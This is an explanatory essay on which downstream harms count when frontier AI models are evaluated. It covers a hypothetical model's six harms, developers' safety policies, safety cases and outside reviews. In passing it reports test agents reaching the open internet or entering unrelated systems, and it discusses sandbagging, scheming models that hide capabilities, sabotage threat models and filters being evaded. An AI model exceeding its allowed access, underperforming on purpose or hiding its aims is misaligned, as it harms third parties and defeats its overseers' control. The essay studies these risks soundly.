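# Which downstream harms should count when a general-purpose AI model is evaluated

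## What has to be decided when the consequences of a model are bounded?

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many kinds of task, and other people can build it into products its developer never designed. Developers evaluate what harm such a model could do before they release it, and increasingly while they train it, sometimes with outside testers and sometimes under a legal duty. Much of the possible harm is downstream harm, which reaches someone through later acts, products or decisions that build on the model. Nobody can study all of these because they have no natural end. Every evaluator therefore works with a boundary of assessment, a stated or implied rule that separates the consequences they must consider from those they may ignore.

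Such rules appear in safety policies, safety cases and impact assessments. A safety policy contains a company's published rules for judging and limiting severe risks from its models. Most safety policies are based on threat models, each of which describes a path from a model's abilities to a specific harm, and on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company promises more assessment or protection. In a safety case, a developer sets out its reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough to use in a stated context. An impact assessment is a study of how a project or system will affect people or the environment, and it must be finished before the decision it concerns.

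### Why bridges and drugs are easier

An engineer who assesses a bridge knows the river, the traffic and the heaviest lorry that may cross. A new bridge can also have remote effects, such as leading to new suburbs or putting a ferry out of business, but the bridge does the same job throughout.

Drugs are a closer comparison. According to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agree with a manufacturer on "end points", measures of success for a particular disease, and then weigh the drug's risks against its benefits. Harm can still affect someone other than the patient. Thalidomide caused terrible birth defects, but it did so when pregnant women took it for morning sickness, a purpose its makers had named.

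*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that risk-management standards begin from a system's intended use. The likely users, the operating conditions and the people at risk all depend on that use. A general-purpose model has no specific intended use, so an evaluator has little basis for identifying them before testing. The AI Now Institute concludes that evaluators will struggle to judge such a model's safety because they do not know the full range of its uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) contains a similar warning about borrowing from the rules for medical devices, which the FDA mostly assesses in narrow contexts.

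Later changes to a model can make it less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models (trained them further on chosen examples) to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or offering unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, so an evaluator who relied on those scores would have missed the change.

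### The stages of a model's life, and who can stop it

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that a release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, and that different parties have the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop.

In pre-training, the developer feeds a model enormous amounts of text, images or sound for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The company's leaders can halt the run. A government with the right powers, or a firm that rents out the chips, could in principle halt it too. But a regulator has to know about a run before it can act, so the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted regulators to require advance notice of large runs.

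The developer next trains the model by reinforcement, rewarding outputs that people prefer or answers that a program can check, such as working code. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in ability come increasingly from techniques applied after pre-training, so an evaluation that ended with pre-training would describe a weaker model than the one people will use. The developer can also stop at this stage, and faces that choice after every round, because developers usually alternate this training with testing.

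Outside evaluators who join the tests can issue warnings or refuse to continue their own part, but the developer decides what happens to the model. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day its staff saw signs that models under test had reached the open internet.

Training time, the period from the decision to train a model until its first use outside training and testing, often ends without the public noticing. The model then enters internal deployment, which is its use inside the company that made it, before or without public release. Frontier companies use their most advanced models this way for weeks or months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026)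 describe models that run with fewer safeguards than the public version and with powers no customer gets, such as launching training runs. Outsiders have no product or user complaints to examine. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug companies, which must submit trial protocols before they test. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. A month later, Rosenbacke and colleagues found no laboratory that had described who outside the company can stop anything.

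External release makes the model available to people outside the company, and the form of release affects whether that access can later be withdrawn. A company that sells access to a service can close accounts or switch the service off. A government can act within its own borders. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) mentions, for example, that Italy's data protection authority temporarily barred ChatGPT from processing Italians' personal data. If the company instead publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy, and there is no way to recall them all.

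Other firms then integrate the model into their own products, and Brown describes seven arrangements for doing so. The developer keeps a high level of control when a customer sends queries through a programming interface, but has less control and knows less about the result when the customer takes the model itself and trains it on new data. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) warn in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that such customers can also raise a model's abilities or weaken its safety features. The customer can withdraw its own product, but it may lack the expertise to see why it should.

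### An imaginary model and six harms

Suppose a company has decided to train a model called Tern. It plans to offer Tern to the public as a chat service and to other firms through a programming interface, and to keep the weights secret. Here are six things that could go wrong.

1. During a security test, an agent running on Tern (a version that acts on computers by itself) enters the systems of a company that has nothing to do with the test.
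2. Thieves steal Tern's weights and use them in cyberattacks.
3. A novice gets help with a biological weapon through the public service.
4. A customer builds Tern into a hiring tool, and the tool discriminates against applicants from one ethnic group.
5. A user in a mental-health crisis turns to the public service, and the conversation harms the user.
6. Employers hand more and more office work to Tern and its rivals, and many workers slowly lose their jobs.

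To decide which of these an evaluation of Tern must cover, someone has to make five choices: whose conduct counts, how far ahead to look, how many causal steps to follow, which kinds and sizes of harm to include, and what to compare the result with.

### The five choices

The harms differ in whose conduct they involve. In harm 1 the agent acts while the developer is in charge of it. Harms 2 and 3 require a criminal, harm 4 requires a customer, and harm 6 requires thousands of employers acting lawfully. Sorting harms by their cause quickly becomes difficult. In *The AI Risk Repository*, whose 2026 edition covers 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) classified each risk by whether a human or an AI system caused it. About a fifth of the risks they could code fitted neither category, because the original framework was unclear or the harm arose between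 the human and the AI system.

Some misuse by strangers is foreseeable, which is the usual reply to developers who feel they should not answer for it. Misuse is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position could have anticipated it at the time, though each body of law adds its own test. Harms 2 and 3 plausibly meet that standard. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes both cyber operations and biological misuse among the activity that the company's staff disrupted over eight months. Ziosi and colleagues write that a proper scope should include misuse scenarios, but that most organisations do not list them systematically.

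A time horizon divides the harms differently. Harm 1 occurs before release, harm 2 can occur as soon as there are weights worth stealing, and harm 6 may take a decade. A short horizon also excludes an effect that isn't on the list. Companies use their internal models to help build the next ones, so, as Kwon and Casper argue, today's decisions about internal use affect which systems the public will get later and how soon.

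The number of causal steps is a separate measure from time, because a long chain can run in seconds. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a workplace mental-health chatbot. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the situation as a crisis, a language model writes a response based on that classification, and a passing moment of stress leads to a formal report. This can happen without any single component failing. Each firm in such a chain usually sees and controls only its own part.

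Their paper also gives a reason to distrust any fixed limit on the number of steps. Something that looks like one component from outside may be several to the engineers who run it. A rule to follow the chain for two steps would therefore include or exclude harm 4 depending on who drew the diagram. It seems better to ask what kind of later decision should relieve the developer of the duty to look further, which is again a question about conduct.

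The broadest lists of harms leave out almost nothing. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) covers foreseeable impacts on individuals, including their health and fundamental rights, and on groups, society and the environment. All six harms fit. Other assessors have good reasons to cover less. Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the previous edition had covered, but kept labour markets. Their scope therefore includes harm 6 but excludes harm 4, as a matter of bias, which few people would guess from the term "frontier risk".

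Deciding how large a harm must be to count is harder than deciding which kinds of harm count. Older industries can write their limits as probabilities. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that a failure which would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. These suit harms 2 and 3, because testers can measure skill at hacking or biology, but they suit harm 4 badly, because a test of ability alone does not reveal a violation of someone's rights. Each case of harm 5 concerns one person, but a public service can have hundreds of millions of users, so an evaluator who judges conversations one at a time will never count the total harm as large.

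The last decision is which baseline to use. Absolute risk is the whole risk a model poses, regardless of what other models exist, while marginal risk is the risk it adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers used several comparisons, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. The choice can change how serious Harm 3 looks, since a model may add substantial risk compared with a library but very little compared with a competitor's chatbot.

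The table applies the choices to Tern. Its last column gives a plausible comparison for each harm, and an evaluator could pick another.

| Harm | Whose conduct | When | Steps after Tern acts or leaves the developer's hands | Kind and size | What might happen without Tern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent enters an outside system | The agent, in the developer's test | Training time | None | Security and privacy; one company | No intrusion |
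| 2. Stolen weights | Thieves and attackers | Any time after pre-training | Attackers choose and hit a target | Crime; possibly very large | Attacks with weaker or public models |
| 3. Biological weapon | A malicious user | After release | The user makes and uses the weapon | Death; possibly on a mass scale | Help from books or a rival chatbot |
| 4. Hiring tool | A customer and the employers it serves | After integration | A firm builds the tool; an employer relies on it | Rights; a group of applicants | Another tool, or a biased recruiter |
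| 5. User in crisis | Tern and the user | After release | At most the user's own response | Health; one person at a time | Another chatbot, a friend, or nobody |
| 6. Lost jobs | Thousands of employers | Over years | Many separate business decisions | Livelihoods; a whole economy | Similar losses through rival models |

A company that counts only events that could kill many people will include harm 3 and perhaps harm 2. If it counts only harm that occurs without another firm or a criminal in between, it includes harms 1 and 5. If it counts only harm that occurs before training ends, it includes harm 1, and also harm 2 if the theft happens by then. Harms 4 and 6 fall outside all of these boundaries, although both are easy to foresee.

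A developer may defer a harm, which means leaving it out of an early evaluation with the intention that someone, often another party, will examine it at a later decision point. The firm that builds the hiring tool is an obvious candidate to examine Harm 4, since it will know which jobs and applicants the tool is for. Harm 1 has no such candidate because the agent is already inside the other company's systems before any later decision point.

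## Which harms do AI companies' own safety policies count, and from what stage?

The largest AI developers' safety policies cover catastrophes and leave nearly everything else to other documents. The companies differ more in how early in a model's life they promise to check for these harms. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since.

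### Anthropic's first two versions

The 2023 announcement *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* limited the policy to risks in which a model "directly causes large scale devastation". Devastation could count as direct even if a person caused it by deliberately misusing the model.

The early policy also applied during training. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates Anthropic's original promise not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm until it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. This meant testing models as they grew. Version 1 required a full round of tests every three months. Version 2, of October 2024, required one whenever a model's "effective compute", which combines the computing power used with the efficiency of the algorithms, had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements made after pre-training. Anthropic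 had found that the three-month interval made its teams test often when they should have been improving the tests. Anthropic (2026) also admits on its page of policy updates that one round finished three days late.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 as version 3, citing a collective action problem: if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the world may end up less safe. The company now separates the plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. The old promise about training is no longer unconditional. GovAI's analysts thought it better to be honest about such limits than to leave in place commitments that a company will not honour, but worried that other companies would treat the change as an excuse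 to weaken their own commitments.

### Which models Anthropic has to report on

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and no later version appears to have replaced it by early December. Zinner (2026) still treated it as the policy in force in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article of 12 November.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of weapon, and the other to models that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. The third covers misaligned AI systems with enough access and skill in high-stakes settings that they could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a later global catastrophe. The fourth covers automated research.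 The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks by users. Anthropic describes a catastrophic risk as one of the most severe potential harms, such as an existential threat or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and deals with its other concerns through its usage policy and its research on social effects.

Anthropic applies these thresholds in Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months. Each report gives the situation as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication, and must cover every model available to the public on that date. A model used only inside the company must be included only if Anthropic has determined that it could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in an earlier report. Any internal model that carries out large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically qualifies.

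Some models need to be examined before the next report, so the policy also requires separate analyses of individual models. The table shows both requirements.

| Where the model is | What brings it into a Risk Report | When Anthropic owes a separate analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Still in training | Nothing | Never |
| In use inside the company | Risks from misalignment or automated research well above those already reported | Within 30 days of determining that those risks significantly exceed any it has publicly analysed |
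| Available to the public | Its release | At release, if it is significantly more capable than the models already analysed |

The 30 days run from the company's determination, and employees may have been using the model for some time by then. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticized the other 30-day rule, on coverage dates, remarking that a lag of up to a month would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. The lag can be much longer for a model released the day after a coverage date. That model might not appear in a Risk Report for about seven months, if Anthropic takes the full 30 days to publish the first report and six months to publish the next. Only a significantly more capable model would need a separate analysis in the meantime.

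If the company behind Tern adopted the same rule, no report would need to mention Tern while it was in training. Once employees began using it, the company would have to decide whether Tern's misalignment and automated research risks were well above those of earlier models. If Tern were simply much better at designing pathogens, the answer could be no, and the company would not have to publish an analysis until release, even though thieves could steal the weights before then. The omission is odd because Anthropic's own industry recommendations treat weight theft as a route to biological catastrophe. A report must examine every listed threat for each model it covers, but only misalignment or automated research risks can require it to cover an unreleased model.

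This is a gap in what Anthropic must publish, and its staff may well test for these risks anyway. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers monitoring during training and a review before internal deployment. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) noted that the report described a model the company did not intend to release.

Anthropic has also gone further in practice than its policy demands. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company postponed a public release in November because its misuse filters were not yet good enough for more capable models. The company also limited employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, and it planned to try waiting two weeks before using such models to train their successors. The reporting rule does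 not cover that last stage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called these actions voluntary first steps that the company hoped to formalise over time. Until it formalises them, it can drop them without breaking its policy.

### A threshold that depends on expectations

The threshold for automated research differs from the others because it measures the speed of a whole field. Anthropic includes it because faster AI research could bring on all the other threats very quickly. The harm is several causal steps away, and the models that would cause it may not exist yet.

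Anthropic can find the threshold met in either of two ways. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, and this requires several things at once:

- The company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. The new rate must be double both what it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models.
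- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
- If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling here means that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would mean fitting two years of gains into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). This is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

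In July 2026 Anthropic decided that its threshold would not be crossed if AI tools only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed sharply. AI would then be responsible for a large part of all progress, but Anthropic would have no particular reason to expect the pace to increase. This makes sense if the aim is to detect a runaway process, but it also means that a company could come to depend heavily on AI for its research without ever reaching the threshold.

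The words "observes or expects" became important in the autumn. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but said it was plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's unpublished figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, compared with the policy's threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

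Five days later, Anthropic made public its decision that it had met the threshold. The announcement appeared in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors that it filed before selling shares to the public. Zinner reports that Anthropic based this finding on its expectations for future models and its general pace of progress, and not on the performance of its current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had published a system card (a report that accompanies a model) for its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it judged, with some uncertainty, had not met the threshold. Both findings can be true because the filing concerns a trend rather than a single model.

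There is a good case for acting on expectations here, because benchmark scores can show that research has sped up only after the research is finished and the new models exist. Anthropic had told investors a week earlier that it had in the past failed to identify an acceleration until afterwards, so a rule based on observed results would probably have been late again. But outsiders can no longer check the finding. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models, and Anthropic did not state in the filing which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

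The practical consequences are also not entirely clear. Anthropic plans to keep and analyse comprehensive logs of its critical AI development work, run ambitious security projects and assess its models' alignment systematically. It must obtain an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold and the report omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. But a finding about future models does not establish which present model, if any, has crossed the threshold. It also may not start the 30-day clock, which depends on a model already in internal use. Anthropic has promised to delay development until it can make a strong safety argument, but only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

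### OpenAI's filters and Google DeepMind's levels

OpenAI has been more explicit about how it chooses which harms to track. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it tracked an area of capability only if it met five criteria. There had to be a plausible causal path to severe harm, and evaluators had to be able to measure the capabilities that could lead to that harm. The harm had to be severe, which meant the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It had to be "net new", meaning that people could not already cause it in the same way without frontier AI. Finally, its effects had to be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

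Three areas met OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put other areas, including sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests) and autonomous replication, in a research category because they did not yet meet the criteria. The criteria predate the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI issued in May 2026.

The tests exclude Tern's remaining harms for different reasons. Discrimination by the hiring tool (harm 4) is not new, since employers discriminated long before language models existed. The user in crisis (harm 5) may suffer irreversible harm, but a single case is far below the severity threshold. Mass job losses (harm 6) could easily cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but the tests exclude them mainly because they happen slowly and governments could respond, even though a slow harm can be larger than a fast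 one. Measurability is the hardest requirement to defend as a test of importance, because it excludes a danger when the evaluators' methods are poor. OpenAI's research category partly addresses this problem, because the company can place a danger there while it works on better tests.

OpenAI also required a model with "High" capability in a tracked area to have sufficient safeguards before release. "Critical" capability, which could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, required safeguards during development as well. It makes sense to require safeguards earlier when the potential harm is greater, but this depends on someone testing the model early enough to notice which level it has reached.

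Google DeepMind organises its Frontier Safety Framework around "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes countermeasures. Version 3, of September 2025, included levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research, along with a more exploratory approach to misalignment. The company had previously reviewed safety cases before external release, and this version extended those reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that had reached its advanced levels for machine-learning research. Like Anthropic, it singled out automated research as a reason to examine how a model is used inside the company before release.

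The two companies changed their lists in opposite directions in 2025. In April, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its framework and left it to other measures, such as its usage rules. In September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The two categories overlap a great deal, though they are not identical, and the science of persuasion is very unlikely to have changed enough in five months to explain the difference.

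### Is a short list worth having if the company writes it?

Anthropic defends its short list on practical grounds. It wants the policy to focus on the main measures against the catastrophic risks it ranks highest, rather than cover every obligation the company has.

The policy's history supports this defence. Testing every three months strained the company's evaluators even when the list was short. Anthropic clarified the definition of the automated research threshold in April 2026 and revised it again in July, and still describes it as difficult to put into practice. A company that tried to write forty thresholds this carefully would probably write most of them badly. A short list also makes it easier for employees and outsiders to notice a broken promise.

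A longer list would also defeat some of the policies' original purpose. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on what such policies were for, includes the hope that they would lead developers to connect capabilities with threat models. That takes detailed work on each path to harm, and few organisations could do it for every entry in a catalogue as long as the one Slattery and colleagues compiled.

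But it may matter who writes the list. The same essay describes a hope that, if political will was strong, regulators would treat voluntary practices as a floor for regulation. If they do, legislators may be less likely to cover harms that companies leave out of their policies.

Companies can also shorten their lists without anyone else's consent. In 2024 Anthropic removed a commitment to protect its less capable models against distillation, in which someone trains another model on a model's outputs. In May 2025 it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its stronger security standard had to withstand. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. Anthropic gave reasons for both changes. For the second, it argued that its biological threat model involved large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which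 was more likely to happen through a way around the safeguards than through theft. That argument is reasonable and may be right, but changes to the policy need approval only from Anthropic's board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees who elect most of the directors.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published by Stelling, Murray and colleagues in December 2025, found that almost none of the twelve companies it covered had a systematic way to search for unknown risks. It graded their frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries, and overall scores were between 8 and 35 per cent. The grades measure what companies wrote down, so a company with good practices but a thin document would score badly. They also predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which requires each Risk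 Report to set out the criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. This lets outsiders criticise the criteria, although GovAI's analysts noted that the reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

The practical defence is a good argument for a short list, but it does little to justify letting the developer choose what goes on it. Someone else could write an equally short list, or at least require the developer to explain each omission to a reviewer it had not selected.

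The defence is even weaker as an explanation of why Anthropic's reporting rule doesn't cover the misuse risks of unreleased models. The company already has tests for biological capabilities and will need their results before a release anyway, so it could run them earlier without inventing a new threat model. However, a developer may train many experimental versions that it never intends to release, and fully testing each one would bring back the rushed evaluations of 2023 and 2024. That is a reason to exempt experiments that few people use, but not a model that much of the company relies on every day, whose weights are worth stealing even if the public never gets access to it.

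## What must a safety case cover, and where may it stop?

A safety policy applies to every model a company makes, while a safety case usually concerns one system. A safety case also requires the developer to show more than that it followed its own rules. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, suggest that a developer could base the argument on the capability thresholds in its policy, but would then have to explain why a model below those thresholds is safe enough to use as planned. Anthropic can follow its reporting rule without explaining why the theft of a model's weights matters less before a release than after it. In a safety case, it would have to explain this unless it had worded the context to exclude theft.

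### The parts of the argument

The developer starts with a top claim, usually that some risk is acceptably low, and states the context in which the claim holds. The top claim is supported by sub-claims that together imply it if they are all true, and the sub-claims are supported by evidence such as test results. Buhl and colleagues call these parts objectives, scope, arguments and evidence. The burden of proof is on the developer, because readers should assume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

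Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a hypothetical model. Anyone with a free account can use the model through a programming interface, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to a staff member. The case's top claim is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The case allows for a year of expected improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software, and for some further training. If the model improves by more than that, the developer must write a new case.

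The top claim in this sketch specifies the kind and size of harm to consider, so an evaluator could ignore discrimination entirely. The context determines whose conduct counts and how far ahead to look. For a bridge, the context would be a river and a volume of traffic. Buhl and colleagues accept that a general-purpose model often has no specific use, and they describe its context largely by who can access the model and how. The safety case then leaves out anyone who gets access by another route, even if that route was foreseeable.

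### One claim in three contexts

Suppose the company behind Tern wants to show that the model does not materially help a novice make a biological weapon (harm 3). Part of its safety case might look like this.

| Part | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Tern does not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. |
| Context | Members of the public use Tern through the chat service, with its filters on, during the next year. |
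| First sub-claim | Tern or its filters refuse nearly all requests for dangerous help. |
| Second sub-claim | A novice who gets past the filters learns too little to matter before staff close the account. |
| Evidence | Attempts by hired testers to defeat the filters; a trial comparing novices who have Tern with novices who have only the internet; records of how quickly staff close accounts. |

If the safety case also covers stolen weights, both sub-claims become useless. Thieves can run Tern on their own computers, without filters or accounts that the company can close, and can train it further until it stops refusing. The company then needs to argue either that thieves cannot get the weights or that Tern would be of little help even with every safeguard removed. It also needs different evidence, such as break-in attempts by a team it has authorized and tests on a version of Tern that its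 own staff have trained not to refuse.

Leaving theft out of a safety case can greatly understate the total risk. Suppose the public service uses up half of the limit of one in ten million in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. Suppose also that there is a 1 per cent chance each year that someone steals the weights, and a one in 10,000 chance that the thieves then cause a disaster of the relevant size. Theft adds a risk of one in a million (0.01 × 0.0001), ten times the limit. Apart from the limit, these numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones with much confidence. But a company could truthfully report that it had met its target for the public service while most of the danger lay elsewhere.

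Internal users change the claim in another way, because employees and contractors may have versions of Tern without the public filters. They may need to study dangerous outputs, or nobody may have thought to switch the filters on. The company might then argue that few people have this access, that it has checked who they are and that it keeps records of what they do. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic first deployed models with filters against help with biological weapons in May 2025, but the filters did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. A safety case limited to the public service could have been sound for those eleven months without covering the contractors' chats.

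Some safety arguments depend less on context than others. If Tern has too little knowledge of biology to help anyone, it hardly matters who uses it. Buhl and colleagues thought developers could argue from inability for 2024 models, but would have to argue from safeguards or the model's own behavioral tendencies once models became significantly more dangerous. A safeguard protects only against people who have to go through it, so how a safety case describes the context matters more now than in 2024.

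### From release back to training

Early proposals allowed AI safety cases to inform decisions about development as well as release. Buhl and colleagues used deployment as their main example but thought a safety case could also inform whether to begin a training run. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) concerned models that hide their true capabilities and objectives. It described the developer's problem as deciding whether such systems were safe enough both to develop and to deploy.

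According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), most of the work that followed concentrated on deployment anyway. The paper approaches the subject from safety engineering, where safety cases go back to the British nuclear industry of 1965. It accepts the established idea that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment", but objects that AI researchers have borrowed the idea of a context without the practice that makes it useful. Engineers start a safety case when development begins and keep revising it until the system is decommissioned. AI researchers have mostly proposed writing one after training, to argue that the finished model does not do anything dangerous.

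Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines. Manufacturers fire birds at engines before selling them, but that test is one step among many, and an engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design. Feakins and colleagues single out an influential 2024 framework by Clymer and colleagues, which applied each safety case to a "deployment window" and mentioned only briefly that developers could adapt it to decisions about continuing training. They also criticize a later suggestion of a separate safety case for pre-training, because a decision made at one stage affects the risks at the next.

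Under their alternative, developers would first identify what could go wrong, then assess and control each risk, set an acceptable level, monitor the result and record all of it formally. Some of the most useful decisions would come before there was a model to test. A developer might change its training methods so that a model never became good at designing weapons. Its managers might also consider whether to build a new kind of model that performed better but whose reasoning was harder for people to follow.

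This helps with a model that has no fixed context. Tern's developer cannot list everything customers will do with Tern, but it knows what decisions it made during training and which hazards each was meant to reduce. If it keeps dangerous biological knowledge out of the model, that protection applies to employees and customers alike, and anyone who stole the model would have to put the knowledge back. The developer can then add to the case as new uses appear.

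But following a model through its life doesn't settle how many other people's decisions a safety case should include. For example, the hiring tool (harm 4) might discriminate because of Tern's training data, the customer's instructions or the way an employer uses the scores. A case that covered Tern from the start of training to the end of service could still leave out the last two.

A more basic objection, which Feakins and colleagues attribute to the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, is that safety cases have bad effects on how developers think, and that developers would do better to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that engineers call cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision "paper safety". This defends the method well but does less to answer the worry about the people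 using it, because an employee whose job is to argue that a model is safe has a reason to favour reassuring evidence whether the work starts early or late.

### Anthropic's August report as a safety case

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 is a useful real example, although it covers many models at once. Its 186 pages cover three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The part on misalignment is the most formal, and Anthropic sets it out as a chain of claims leading to an overall rating. One of those claims is that its threat modelling is sufficient.

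A safety case can state which threats it covers as context, without defending the choice. Anthropic instead presents its choice of threats as a claim, which is an improvement because reviewers can dispute it. This is also the hardest kind of claim to support. Tests can provide evidence that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by a path on the list, but they provide little evidence about whether the list is complete.

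An earlier Anthropic report covered both indirect harms and future models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the report concluded that two Claude models posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that would "contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". This wording includes actions that cause only part of the damage, with the rest coming later. Anthropic also argued that its assessment would hold for future models within a stated scope. This can save a company a lot of repeated work, but the argument depends on a reliable test of whether a new model is similar enough to the old ones.

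By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and Axios reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason. No single break-in by a test agent (harm 1) would count as a catastrophe, but the incidents were evidence of how models behave when they have the chance to do damage. An evaluator who discards harms below the severity threshold may therefore lose some of the best evidence about larger ones.

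Anthropic's report covered an unreleased model, "Model 2", which the company described as slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5 but weaker in some areas. The report did not cover Claude Opus 5, which came out after the coverage date of 15 July. Anthropic published the report on 14 August, the last day its policy allowed.

The report also leaves out mass job losses and misleading answers, because Anthropic confined it to catastrophic risks. That is a defensible way to keep the report manageable, and it still runs to 186 pages. Leaving cyberattacks out of the core threats is harder to defend. As thezvi pointed out, Anthropic did this even though incidents involving hacking had just led it to raise the misalignment rating. If someone stole Tern's weights and used them for cyberattacks (harm 2), the harm would not clearly belong to any of the three threats.

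### What outside reviewers could check

METR reviewed two parts of the August report under very different conditions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers in this position can check whether the claims support the rating, but they are unlikely to discover a fact that the company left out.

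METR had much more information for the part on automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training, and interviewed researchers. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models.

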